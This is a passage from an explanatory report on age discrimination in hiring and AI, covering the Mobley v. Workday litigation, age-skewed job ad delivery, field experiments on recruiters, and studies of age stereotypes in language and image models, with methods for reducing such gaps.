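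The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026) and told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Even if that is true, the tools could still respond to proxies for age, such as graduation years or long experience.

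Workday's main early defence was that it only sells software. Rita Lin, the federal judge in California who is hearing the case, rejected this in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She ruled that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates the task of rejecting or advancing candidates to it. By contrast, a maker of spreadsheet software would not be liable if an employer used the software to sort people by birthdate and remove everyone over 40.

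Lin accepted that software could plausibly infer Mobley's age from his work history and 1995 graduation. She let the disparate impact claims continue but dismissed the claims of intentional age and race discrimination, because knowing about a tool's harmful effects is not the same as intending them. At that stage, she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

### The collective action

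In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to send notices inviting other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) is a preliminary decision whose only direct effect was to permit these notices. Mobley had to make substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, but he didn't yet have to prove that the software had harmed anyone.

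Workday argued that it does not recommend candidates, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. Lin pointed to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which uses AI to extract skills from a job posting and a résumé, then rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday replied that employers can turn its AI features off or ignore them. Lin decided that the whole group shared the central question of whether the system disadvantages people over 40, however much weight each employer gave to the results. A Workday spokesperson told KEYT that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence".

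Notice of the lawsuit went to people who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were 40 or older when they applied. KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* lists 7 March 2026 as the deadline to join. More than 15,000 people joined the lawsuit.

### The 2026 rulings

In January 2026 Workday argued that the ADEA doesn't allow disparate impact claims by applicants. It cited the two appeals court rulings and failed attempts in Congress to add applicants to the relevant clause. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that an arm of AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, asked Lin to reject the argument.

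She did so on 6 March. According to HR Dive, she gave little weight to the failed amendments and was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the law covers applicants. Workday had also argued that a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, which ended courts' duty to defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, undermined an earlier California decision in favour of applicants. Lin answered that the earlier decision had not depended on such deference. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing (2026) thinks the order changed little, because courts had allowed such claims for years. But the order does not bind other courts, and applicants in the states covered by the two contrary rulings still cannot rely on it.

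Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists several later rulings. Around the start of June, Lin decided that Workday did not have to hand over data from its bias tests, because attorney-client privilege protected them. In early July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether applicants can bring impact claims. On 22 June, she had allowed claims under California law to continue. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs had linked these claims to California by alleging that Workday designs and runs its screening tools there.

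On 14 September the plaintiffs asked to bring further claims on behalf of whole classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

- Employers decide whom to reject, and each one chooses which features to use.
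- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that the challenged AI features ever scored or screened them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over contain no ages.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

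### What the Workday evidence proves

No court has decided whether Workday's software disadvantages older applicants. The rulings so far concern which claims can continue and who can join them.

Long runs of rejections are weak evidence about the software. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But chances vary greatly between jobs and people. Someone with a 2 per cent chance each time would have a 13 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row. People who join a lawsuit about rejection are also more likely than others to have had many rejections.

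The same selection weakens Workday's comparison between employers. People who joined because employers kept rejecting them will mostly report rejections whether or not an employer had turned on the AI features. Their rejection rates could therefore be similar with and without the features, even if the features halved older applicants' chances.

A better test would compare how far older and younger applicants advanced at the same employers before and after the employers turned a feature on. This requires applicants' ages or good estimates of them. An auditor could in principle estimate ages from graduation years, the same proxy that might let software disadvantage older people.

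### Who sees a job advert

Older people can also miss a job because they never see the advert. In December 2017 ProPublica and the *New York Times* reported that dozens of large employers had shown job adverts on Facebook only to people of certain ages. Verizon, for example, had aimed an advert for financial planning jobs at people aged 25 to 36 in or around Washington. ProPublica also bought job adverts on Google and LinkedIn that excluded people over 40, and both companies approved them. Facebook defended targeting by age as an accepted practice, comparable to placing adverts in magazines for younger readers. The comparison is imperfect because a 60-year-old can buy such a magazine but can't find out which adverts Facebook has withheld.

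In 2019 the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken the law with Facebook adverts that excluded older people, women or both. That year, Facebook settled lawsuits by civil rights groups and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode.

Removing these options did not stop Facebook's own software from sorting people by age. Facebook let advertisers upload a list of people, such as current customers, and found similar users to show an advert to. After the settlement, it offered job advertisers a version of this tool that did not use age or sex. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues compared the two versions in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* by uploading lists skewed by age or sex and measuring who received the adverts. The new version produced audiences with much the same skew as the old one, which is good evidence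 that a real system can recover age from proxies.

An advertiser who sets no limits on who can see an advert can still reach an audience skewed by age. Platforms usually show an advert to the people they expect to respond at the lowest cost. Suppose an employer pays to show an advert 500 times and the eligible audience is 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people. If the platform predicts that 1.1 per cent of the younger people and 1.0 per cent of the older people will click, it gets the most clicks by showing the advert only to younger people. Predictions vary between individuals, so the real split would be less extreme, but a slight difference in predicted interest can still cause a large difference in how often each group sees the advert.

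Advertising prices also affect who sees a job advert. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and targeted it at both men and women. More men than women saw it, largely because other advertisers pay more to reach young women.

The person pictured in an advert also affects who sees it. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, ran Facebook adverts that differed only in the person shown. They used stock photographs and computer-generated faces, which let them change a person's apparent age while keeping other features similar. The older the person in the picture, the older the audience tended to be, except that pictures of young women went disproportionately to older men. An employer who illustrates a vacancy with 25-year-olds may therefore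 reach fewer older applicants without intending to.

After a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing adverts, Facebook's parent company, Meta, stopped letting advertisers use its tool for finding users similar to a chosen audience for job adverts. It also built a system to make the people who see a housing advert more representative of those eligible to see it, and later extended the system to job adverts. The settlement's targets covered sex and estimated race or ethnicity but not age, so meeting them would not show that older people see a fair share of job adverts.

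The wording of a job advert can deter older people from applying. In *Help Really Wanted?*, Burn, Firoozi and colleagues (2023) posted adverts for artificial jobs and randomly added phrases related to age stereotypes, such as those about technological skill. The phrases came from real adverts and did not mention age, but they reduced the share of applicants over 40. The researchers estimate that such wording can reduce the hiring of older people by about as much as employers' direct discrimination does.

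### How human recruiters treat age

Hiring software should be compared with what recruiters do without it. Researchers measure this in field experiments by sending employers fictitious applications that are similar except for age, then counting how many receive a call or an email.

Neumark, Burn and Button (2019), in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, sent more than 40,000 applications for over 13,000 jobs in 12 American cities. The applicants were around 30, 50 or 65, and their graduation years indicated their ages. These are some of the response rates:

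| Job | Aged 29 to 31 | Aged 64 to 66 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration (women) | 14.4% | 7.6% | 0.53 |
| Sales (women) | 28.7% | 18.4% | 0.64 |
| Sales (men) | 20.9% | 14.7% | 0.70 |

All three ratios fail the four-fifths rule. Women of about 50 who applied for administrative jobs also did worse than younger women, with a response rate of 10.3 per cent and a ratio of 0.72. The evidence of discrimination was weaker for men who applied to be janitors or security guards.

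Earlier experiments often gave older and younger applicants the same short work history. A 65-year-old with only ten years of experience may appear to have a long gap in employment, so employers could have been reacting to the gap rather than to age. The new study therefore included older applicants with long careers and allowed for the possibility that older applicants vary more in ways a résumé does not show. After these corrections, the evidence of discrimination remained strong for older women but became considerably weaker for older men.

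For *Age Discrimination in Hiring Decisions* (2019), Carlsson and Eriksson sent Swedish employers more than 6,000 applications from fictitious people aged 35 to 70. The response rate began to fall substantially when applicants were in their early forties and was very low near retirement age, and the fall was steeper for women. This gradual decline suggests that a hiring model whose scores dropped suddenly at 50 would misrepresent the bias in the decisions it learned from.

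Software trained on decisions like these would tend to learn the same preference, but removing the software would not give older applicants a fair chance. The ratio of 0.77 that auditors found for women aged 46 to 55 at Barcelona's employment agency is close to the 0.72 for American women of about 50. The countries, jobs and outcomes differ too much for these ratios to show whether recruiters or software are fairer. A direct comparison would give both the same applications, as some of the chatbot tests in the next section do.

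Hiring software could do more harm than the average recruiter even if it is no more biased, because many employers may use the same model. An older applicant whom one recruiter rejects may appeal to another with different preferences, but a model used by 100 employers repeats its mistakes about an applicant at each of them.

### What the rules require on age

New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software do not test for age bias, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could pass. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, state auditors reported that city officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases in the same group.

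Other rules leave employers to decide how to test for age bias. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. But someone still has to discover that the software treated older applicants worse.

The European Union's AI Act classes software as high-risk if employers use it to target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Providers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, which in EU employment law includes discrimination against people of any age. The Act does not define age groups or set a minimum impact ratio. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

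Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory in enforcing civil rights laws. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley's case. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a September 2025 memo directing the agency's offices to close, by the end of that month, all investigations based only on disparate impact. The people affected received letters from the agency that allowed them to sue on their own. One of them, a former Amazon delivery driver whose complaint included an age claim, sued the EEOC for closing her case.

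The change matters especially to older applicants because, according to Seyfarth, much of the EEOC's past work on hiring focused on age. An order to federal agencies does not change the ADEA, so private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue. But a rejected applicant rarely knows which software an employer used or how it scored other people, and federal investigators are now less likely to find out.

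In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main law on race and sex discrimination at work, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The opinion does not address the ADEA. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the official timetable projected a final decision in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued it. Rescinding the guidelines would remove a familiar benchmark without changing what the ADEA requires.

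## How language and image models portray and rate older people

Recruiters can paste a résumé into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a score, or ask what kind of person would suit a job. The chatbot runs on a language model trained on a vast amount of text that people wrote for other purposes. That text includes many remarks about young and old people, and the model can pick up stereotypes from them.

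### Sentiment tools and word embeddings

Researchers first looked for such stereotypes in simpler software, including sentiment tools, which score text such as product reviews as positive or negative. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) examined how 15 of these tools treat words related to age. They also examined 10 sets of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. In a shorter version of the paper (2019), they report significant age bias in many of the tools and embeddings.

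The usual way to test a sentiment tool for age bias is to change only the age in a sentence and see whether the score changes. *BTC-SAM* (2025) used language models to write pairs of such sentences and tried them on 14 newer sentiment tools. More than one tool mislabelled a pair about a couple, elderly in one version and teenage in the other, who "sat on their porch, sipping tea and listening to classic music". The phrase "teenager couple" is awkward, so the tools may have reacted to that as well as to age.

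A sentiment tool can acquire age bias from text that isn't about people. Suppose a developer trains one on film reviews. Bad reviews often contain phrases like "the same old jokes", so the tool gives "old" a weight of −0.4, while "young" gets 0.2. The scores for "my old neighbour bakes bread" and "my young neighbour bakes bread" then differ by 0.6, although neither sentence expresses an opinion. A researcher who used this tool to study attitudes to ageing would find hostility that the writers never expressed.

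Word embeddings pick up associations from the company that words keep. Training gives similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. Researchers usually compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The similarity score between two words ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when the words occur in more similar contexts. A word's association with age is its average similarity to a group of "older" words minus its average similarity to a group of "younger" words. If "chairman" averages 0.5 with the older group and 0.2 with the younger one, its association is 0.3. If "intern" averages 0.3 with the older group and 0.5 with the younger one, its association is −0.2.

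Modern language models learn by predicting the next word. If "frail" follows "the elderly man was" more often than it follows "the man was" in the training text, the model will also give it a higher probability after the first phrase. Image generators learn from captioned pictures. If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women in their thirties, a request for a nurse will tend to produce a woman of about that age.

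### How later training changes the answers

Developers rarely release a language model straight after this first stage. They usually train it further on examples of good answers, or on ratings of its own answers. In one common method, each answer earns a reward, and for any two possible answers the training aims at

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

Here d is the difference between the two rewards, and β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model recommends the younger of two equally good applicants 60 per cent of the time, or at odds of 1.5. If recommending the younger applicant gets a reward 1 point lower than recommending the older one, and β is 1, the odds fall to 0.55. The model now recommends the younger applicant only 36 per cent of the time, so training has reversed the bias instead of removing it.

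Such training may change a model's stated opinions more than its other behaviour. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people, but still tended to choose men's names when asked who should lead a management workshop. The same could happen with age if the raters saw many questions about whether employers should discriminate but few résumés with old graduation dates.

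Later training can also go wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) includes two sample answers about hiring. One concludes that age should never be a factor, while the other recommends younger applicants, partly because they left school more recently.

### Women's and men's ages online

In the largest study of age in online material, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined how age and sex combine in almost 1.4 million pictures and videos from Flickr, Google, IMDb, Wikipedia and YouTube. For the main part, they searched Google for 3,495 kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid workers to judge the age and sex of each face. Few of the workers were over 55, but a check on faces of known age found no tendency to misjudge the age of one sex more than the other.

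Women looked younger than men in every source. The gap is easiest to interpret for celebrities, because their ages are on record:

| Source | Images | How much younger the women were |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 451,562 | 6.5 years |
| Google (the CACD collection) | 149,889 | 5.4 years |
| Wikipedia | 57,972 | 3.3 years |

Celebrities don't represent the general population, so Guilbeault and colleagues also compared Google images of people in 867 occupations with US census data. The census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. In service and production jobs, women were older than men in every census year examined, but men looked older in the images. In sales, management and natural resources, the age gap between women and men was larger in the images than in any census year.

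This comparison is rough because the census figures give ages by sex only for five broad industries, so the researchers could not check whether, for example, female doctors really are younger than male ones. They also found that men looked older than women more often in high-status and well-paid occupations, but the correlations were only about 0.1.

The researchers found a similar pattern in text. They measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, associates each of the 3,495 kinds of people with men and with older ages. The two associations correlated at 0.87, and eight other models gave similar results. "Older" here may only mean adult. For the simpler models, the younger words were "child", "teenager" and "adolescent", and the older ones were "adult", "senior" and "elder", so "chairman" could score as older just because chairmen are adults. The result is good evidence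 that these models associate women with youth, but weak evidence about how they represent people over 65.

### What image searches did to people's estimates

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether such pictures affect what people believe. In November 2023, 459 Americans each estimated the average age of people in 22 occupations. One group searched Google for a picture of someone in each occupation and uploaded it before giving an estimate. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples, instead.

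For the same occupation, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.5 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. Compared with the control group, estimates were 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man. These differences add up to only 2.4 years, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison.

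The researchers randomly assigned people to search for occupations or for unrelated things, but the participants chose which picture to upload. Someone who already thought of dancers as young women may have picked a young woman for that reason. A further analysis partly addresses this problem. In the control group, people who thought an occupation was mostly female estimated its average age as 2.15 years lower than people who thought it was mostly male. Searching for pictures of occupations widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is fairly small and probably the best estimate of the pictures' effect.

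Control participants also gave an ideal age for hiring someone in each occupation. The more they associated an occupation with men, the higher the ideal age they gave (correlation of 0.58).

### Résumés that ChatGPT wrote and scored

In June 2024, the same researchers had GPT-4o mini, one of the models behind ChatGPT, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most of the requests included one of 32 names, 16 women's and 16 men's, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The résumés with women's names described people who were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names. When the request included no name and the model generated one, the age gap was 1.3 years.

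GPT-4o mini then scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher. The correlation between age and score was 0.27, so age accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation. With occupation and name held constant, each additional year of age added about 0.04 points, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Scores rose more steeply with age for men, and older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

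The model may have scored older applicants higher because of their experience rather than their age, since it had invented the résumés and given older applicants longer careers. To separate the effects of age and experience, the researchers would have had to compare a 35-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same relevant experience.

The gap between women and men is harder to attribute to something other than bias, because the requests differed only in the name. A woman who asks a chatbot to draft her résumé normally supplies her own dates, so the invented ages matter less to her. They could matter more if a company used invented résumés to train or test its hiring software.

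### Asking for an opinion or a suggestion

*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten chatbots about age directly. Each chatbot responded to the statement that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and to the reverse statement, 360 times each across 12 languages. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The last column below is half the difference between the two statements' average scores.

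| Model | "Younger workers benefit organisations more" | "Older workers benefit organisations more" | Lean towards older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.94 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.92 | −0.43 | 0.25 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | −0.07 |

Nine of the ten models leaned towards older workers, but mostly because they disagreed more strongly with the statement favouring younger workers than with the one favouring older workers. Eight rejected both statements on average, Gemini was neutral about the one favouring older workers, and only Llama agreed with it. The paper describes most of these results as weak support for older workers, but its own scoring formula implies disagreement. A fair adviser would ideally reject both statements. The models may have rejected the one favouring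 the young more strongly because of later training, since complaints about age discrimination usually concern older workers.

The legal scholar Alysia Blackham told ChatGPT that she was a technology employer looking for workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas", and asked what age group to hire (*Over 45 and looking for a job?*, 2026). It suggested people aged 21 to 30, and also those aged 30 to 45. When she repeated the test some months later, it suggested people in their thirties to fifties.

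ChatGPT also drafted a job advert for her with phrases such as "fail fast" and "a fresh perspective". The advert's wording may matter more than the age ranges, because few employers would ask a chatbot for an age group but many ask for help with adverts. The field experiment by Burn and colleagues described earlier also found that stereotyped wording deters applicants over 40. Still, two conversations can't show how often ChatGPT writes this way. Blackham's question also invited a stereotyped answer by asking for an age group and naming qualities that people often associate with youth.

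### Names as a clue to age

A first name can also suggest a person's age. In *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) used 117 American names that people associate with someone under 30 or over 45. They gave six models pairs of candidates of the same race and sex, such as Hunter and Donald, stated that the two had identical qualifications, and made the model choose one for a job.

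The models' choices mostly matched the typical age of workers in each job. For jobs where the typical worker is over 45, such as chief executive, all six models chose the older-sounding name more often, with a few exceptions. For jobs where the typical worker is under 30, such as cashier, five of the six generally chose the younger-sounding name. The sixth, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, chose older-sounding names for every kind of job. Depending on the model, the difference was statistically significant for 25 to 29 of the 30 jobs.

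The pattern was weaker when the researchers grouped names by the real average age of the people who have them. The models therefore seem to have learned which names sound old, and those aren't always the names older people have.

Because the models had to choose, even a slight association could produce a lopsided result. A person who thought the candidates were equal could toss a coin, but a model that assigns "Donald" a very slightly higher probability may choose it every time. The test detects associations well but exaggerates their effect on real decisions, where candidates differ in many ways.

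Bhetwal and colleagues had five small models fill a gap in 30 sentences with one of two names. Some pairs matched a name popular in the 1980s with one popular in the 2010s, and four of the five models tended to choose the 1980s name. This is weak evidence about old age, because people born in the 1980s were between 36 and 46 in 2026, and those born in the 2010s were mostly still at school. Some sentences were about filing taxes or a 45th birthday, and for those the 1980s name was the better answer.

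### Why the tests disagree

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Score résumés that it had written | Older applicants scored higher, especially men |
| Guey and colleagues | Agree or disagree with a general statement | Nine of ten models leaned towards older workers |
| Blackham | Suggest an age group | Up to 45, then up to the fifties |
| Kamruzzaman and Kim | Choose between two names for a job | Usually the name that fitted the job's typical age |
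| Bhetwal and colleagues | Choose between two names for a sentence | Usually the 1980s name |

The models' association of age with experience and authority, and of youth with energy and novelty, may explain most of these results. If so, their ratings depend on which qualities the prompt brings up. They would tend to rate older people higher when asked about the quality of a résumé, and younger people higher when asked for "enthusiasm and new ideas". The same chatbot could favour a 60-year-old for finance director and a 25-year-old for a start-up's marketing team.

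The studies also tested different models. GPT-4o mini is older than several of the models Guey and colleagues tested, and most of the models in the name tests are small enough to run on a single computer. Developers also change chatbots without renaming them, which may be why Blackham got two different answers, although a chatbot's answers can vary from one run to the next.

Small details of a test can affect a model's choices more than age does. In the test by Bhetwal and colleagues, the odds that a model would choose whichever name came first ranged from about 2.5 to 22. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models as résumé screeners and found the opposite tendency. All four chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two chose the weaker résumé more than half the time when it came second.

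The order in which a model sees two résumés can make it seem biased by age when it isn't. Suppose a model chooses the second of two equally good résumés 75 per cent of the time, regardless of the applicants' ages. If a tester always puts the older applicant second, the model will seem to favour older people by three to one. If the tester runs every pair in both orders, the model will choose the older applicant 50 per cent of the time, which correctly indicates no age bias.

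In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave six open models résumés that presented the same qualifications in different words and layouts, and found that the models' decisions were unstable. This could affect older applicants if they tend to phrase or format their résumés differently, even if the model ignores age.

### Which test best predicts a real decision

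The audit by Roy and colleagues tested for bias using surnames associated with caste in India and with race in the United States, and found little or no consistent effect. It did not test age, but it shows why the form of a model's answer matters. The researchers started with a résumé for each of 14 jobs, then removed required qualifications or added desirable ones to make 210 versions. Scores from 0 to 100 responded to these changes more reliably than yes-or-no decisions did. One model's average score for a software engineer fell from 72 to 59.5 after three required skills were removed, yet the model still shortlisted the résumé every time.

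A difference in scores between age groups may therefore have no effect if an employer asks only for a yes or a no, but a large effect if the employer selects the applicants with the highest scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and older applicants score 1.2 points higher on average, as the GPT-4o mini results would predict for a 30-year age gap. If 10 per cent of the younger applicants pass the cut-off, about 19 per cent of the older ones do.

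The best way to predict how a model will make a real decision is to test it on a close copy of that decision. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) nearly does this for race and sex. It uses 6,007 real adverts for entry-level jobs and creates four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair have the same education, work history and age, and differ only in name.

An age version should include older applicants with long careers as well as short ones, as the field experiment by Neumark and colleagues did, so that apparent gaps in employment don't distort the result. It should also cover jobs with different age stereotypes, present each pair in both orders, repeat each request several times, and use the employer's own instructions and cut-off. None of the five tests in the table above does all this for age. The résumé scores come closest to a hiring decision, but they mix age with experience,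 and opinions about older workers in general are probably the weakest guide to such a decision.

### Stories about older people

Stereotypes can also do harm outside hiring. People use chatbots to write fiction, teaching materials and bedtime stories, and if they don't mention an age, they leave the model to choose one. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had versions of Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama write 594 stories of about 500 words on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking and making friends. They requested a third of the stories for "an older adult", a third for "a younger adult" and a third for "a person".

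When the request mentioned only "a person", the 198 main characters had a median age of 30. Only 6 per cent were between 40 and 59, and only 15 characters were 60 or over, all from Gemini. Characters in the stories for older adults had a median age of 72, so middle age was largely missing from the whole collection.

Only 24 per cent of the "person" stories stated an age, so another language model estimated most of these ages from clues such as retirement. Its estimates may themselves be biased, but the median was also 30 in the stories that stated an age.

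Part of the pattern may arise because models favour the most likely option. Suppose a model gives a character a 50 per cent chance of being young, 30 per cent of being middle-aged and 20 per cent of being old. Developers can make its output less random by, for example, squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to total 100 per cent. The chances then become about 66, 24 and 11 per cent, so the most common age becomes even more common. Such narrowing can be extreme in the choice of names. Gemini called 64 of its 66 older main characters Arthur.

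Older people also had different roles in the stories. A younger character helped the main character in about 55 per cent of the stories about older adults, while someone of the same age helped in 8 per cent. Older main characters solved the central problem themselves in 46 per cent of their stories, compared with 57 per cent for younger ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

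The researchers then read a selection of the stories closely. Older characters had often lost a spouse or friends, and used technology to stay independent, while younger ones used it to explore or to get ahead. Some of the help older characters received took decisions away from them. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home for his safety, and in another, a refrigerator says, "I have locked the protein drawer for your protection."

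The problem with these stories is how often the same elements recur. Any one story would be unremarkable, since many older people are widowed and get help from their children. The study did not compare the stories with ones that people wrote on the same topics, so it can't show whether the models stereotype older people more than human authors do. Sojib and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues that did compare models with people, though not in stories. It found that the models expressed less hostility towards older people than people did, but about as much of the kind of ageism that combines warmth with an assumption that older people are less capable.

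### Messages aimed at older people

Campaigns can use language models to write a different message for each group of voters or customers. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write short messages about energy and climate for men and women in four age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over. Some messages supported fossil fuels and others supported clean energy.

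In a first set of 48 messages, Islam counted words associated with age stereotypes, such as "kind" and "caring" for warmth. For each model, an odds ratio compares how common warm words were among all the counted words in messages for people aged 65 and over with how common they were in messages for everyone else. The ratio was 6.3 for GPT-4o and Llama and 3.4 for Mistral, where 1 would mean no difference.

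These ratios are imprecise because each model wrote only four of the 48 messages for people aged 65 and over. For example, if 6 of the 20 counted words in those four messages were warm, compared with 6 of 60 in the messages for everyone else, the odds ratio would be (6/14) / (6/54), or 3.9. If two of those six warm words had not been warm, it would have been 2.3.

A second set of 1,320 messages included a theme, such as patriotism or health, and a US region. It had 110 messages per model for each age group, so it is a better basis for comparison. Messages for older people again tended to use warmer and more traditional language. Islam also measured how forcefully the messages urged people to act, and the differences between age groups varied by model.

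A warmer message isn't necessarily worse, and some older readers may prefer it, but it becomes a problem if older people get less information or a narrower set of reasons. One message to older men, for example, promoted clean energy as a way to save money for fishing trips. The study counted words and did not collect anyone's opinion of the messages.

### Pictures of older people

Stypinska uses the term "visual ageism" for media that show older people too rarely or in a prejudiced way. Image generators could add to it, and Sojib and colleagues cite research that found stereotyped portrayals of older people in AI-generated pictures. There is more detailed evidence about collections of training images, which contain few older people and often show women as younger than men. In UTK, a collection of faces from across the web, the women are on average 5.1 years younger than the men, according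 to its age labels. In CelebV-HQ, a set of celebrity videos, the labels describe 33 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men as young.

A researcher could check an image generator by requesting several hundred pictures of, for example, "an accountant" and comparing the ages with those of real accountants. Software that estimates ages from faces would make this quick, but it tends to underestimate older people's ages, so the generator would seem to leave out more of them than it does. People of different ages should therefore judge at least a sample of the pictures, counting the older people and noting what they are doing.

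## Methods for reducing age gaps in performance

Developers can try to close an age gap at almost any stage of development. They can collect more data, change how much each example counts, generate artificial examples, change the training objective, correct the finished model's outputs, or set different decision thresholds for different age groups.

The early evidence on these methods is limited. In a search that ended in January 2022, Chu and colleagues screened 7,903 abstracts, read 310 papers in full and found eight studies that had tried to reduce bias against older adults. Six used photographs of faces, one used photographs of hands and one used brain scans. None dealt with speech, text, hiring or credit. The search probably missed some work because it relied on papers using the word "bias", which an engineer who improves a speech recogniser for older voices may not use.

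### Collecting more data

A group's error usually falls quickly with the first examples and slowly after that. A rough rule is

error = floor + k / √n

A group's error rate can be modelled as floor + k/√n, where n is the number of examples from the group, k is a constant, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose a system has 100 photographs of people over 70, an error rate of 30 per cent for that group, and a floor of 10 per cent. Adding 300 photographs of people over 70 would lower the error to 20 per cent, and having 1,600 in total would lower it to 15 per cent. If the system already had 10,000 photographs of younger people and k were the same for them, adding 300 more would lower their error by only about 0.03 percentage points.

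Developers can estimate how far more data would reduce the error for older people by training a model on a quarter, half and then all of their data. If the error barely changes between half and all of the data, more data of the same kind won't help much.

New examples also have to come from the underrepresented age group. Chu and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Zou and colleagues, who added pictures from Wikipedia to the FG-Net collection to train software that estimates age. Many of the new pictures showed people in their forties and fifties, and the errors for these groups fell to about the level for people in their twenties and thirties. Few showed anyone older, and the mean absolute error was still about 17 years for people in their sixties and 30 years for people in their seventies. The software must have estimated that many people in their seventies were in their forties. These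 large errors can't be seen in the overall error, which improved from 8.6 to 8.25 years.

Fine-tuning can make a small collection of examples more useful. Developers train a model on a large collection, then continue training it on a few examples from the group they care about. In *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (2019), Taati, Zhao and colleagues tried this with the two facial landmark methods described earlier, training both on cognitively healthy older adults and then fine-tuning them on older adults with dementia.

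Chu and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning, the active appearance model met the 5 per cent error limit in 91 per cent of images, up from 87 per cent. The share meeting the 4 per cent limit also rose, to between 75 and 80 per cent. The neural network did not improve at either limit, although it had plenty of room to do so at the stricter one. Developers therefore can't assume that data that helped one model will help another.

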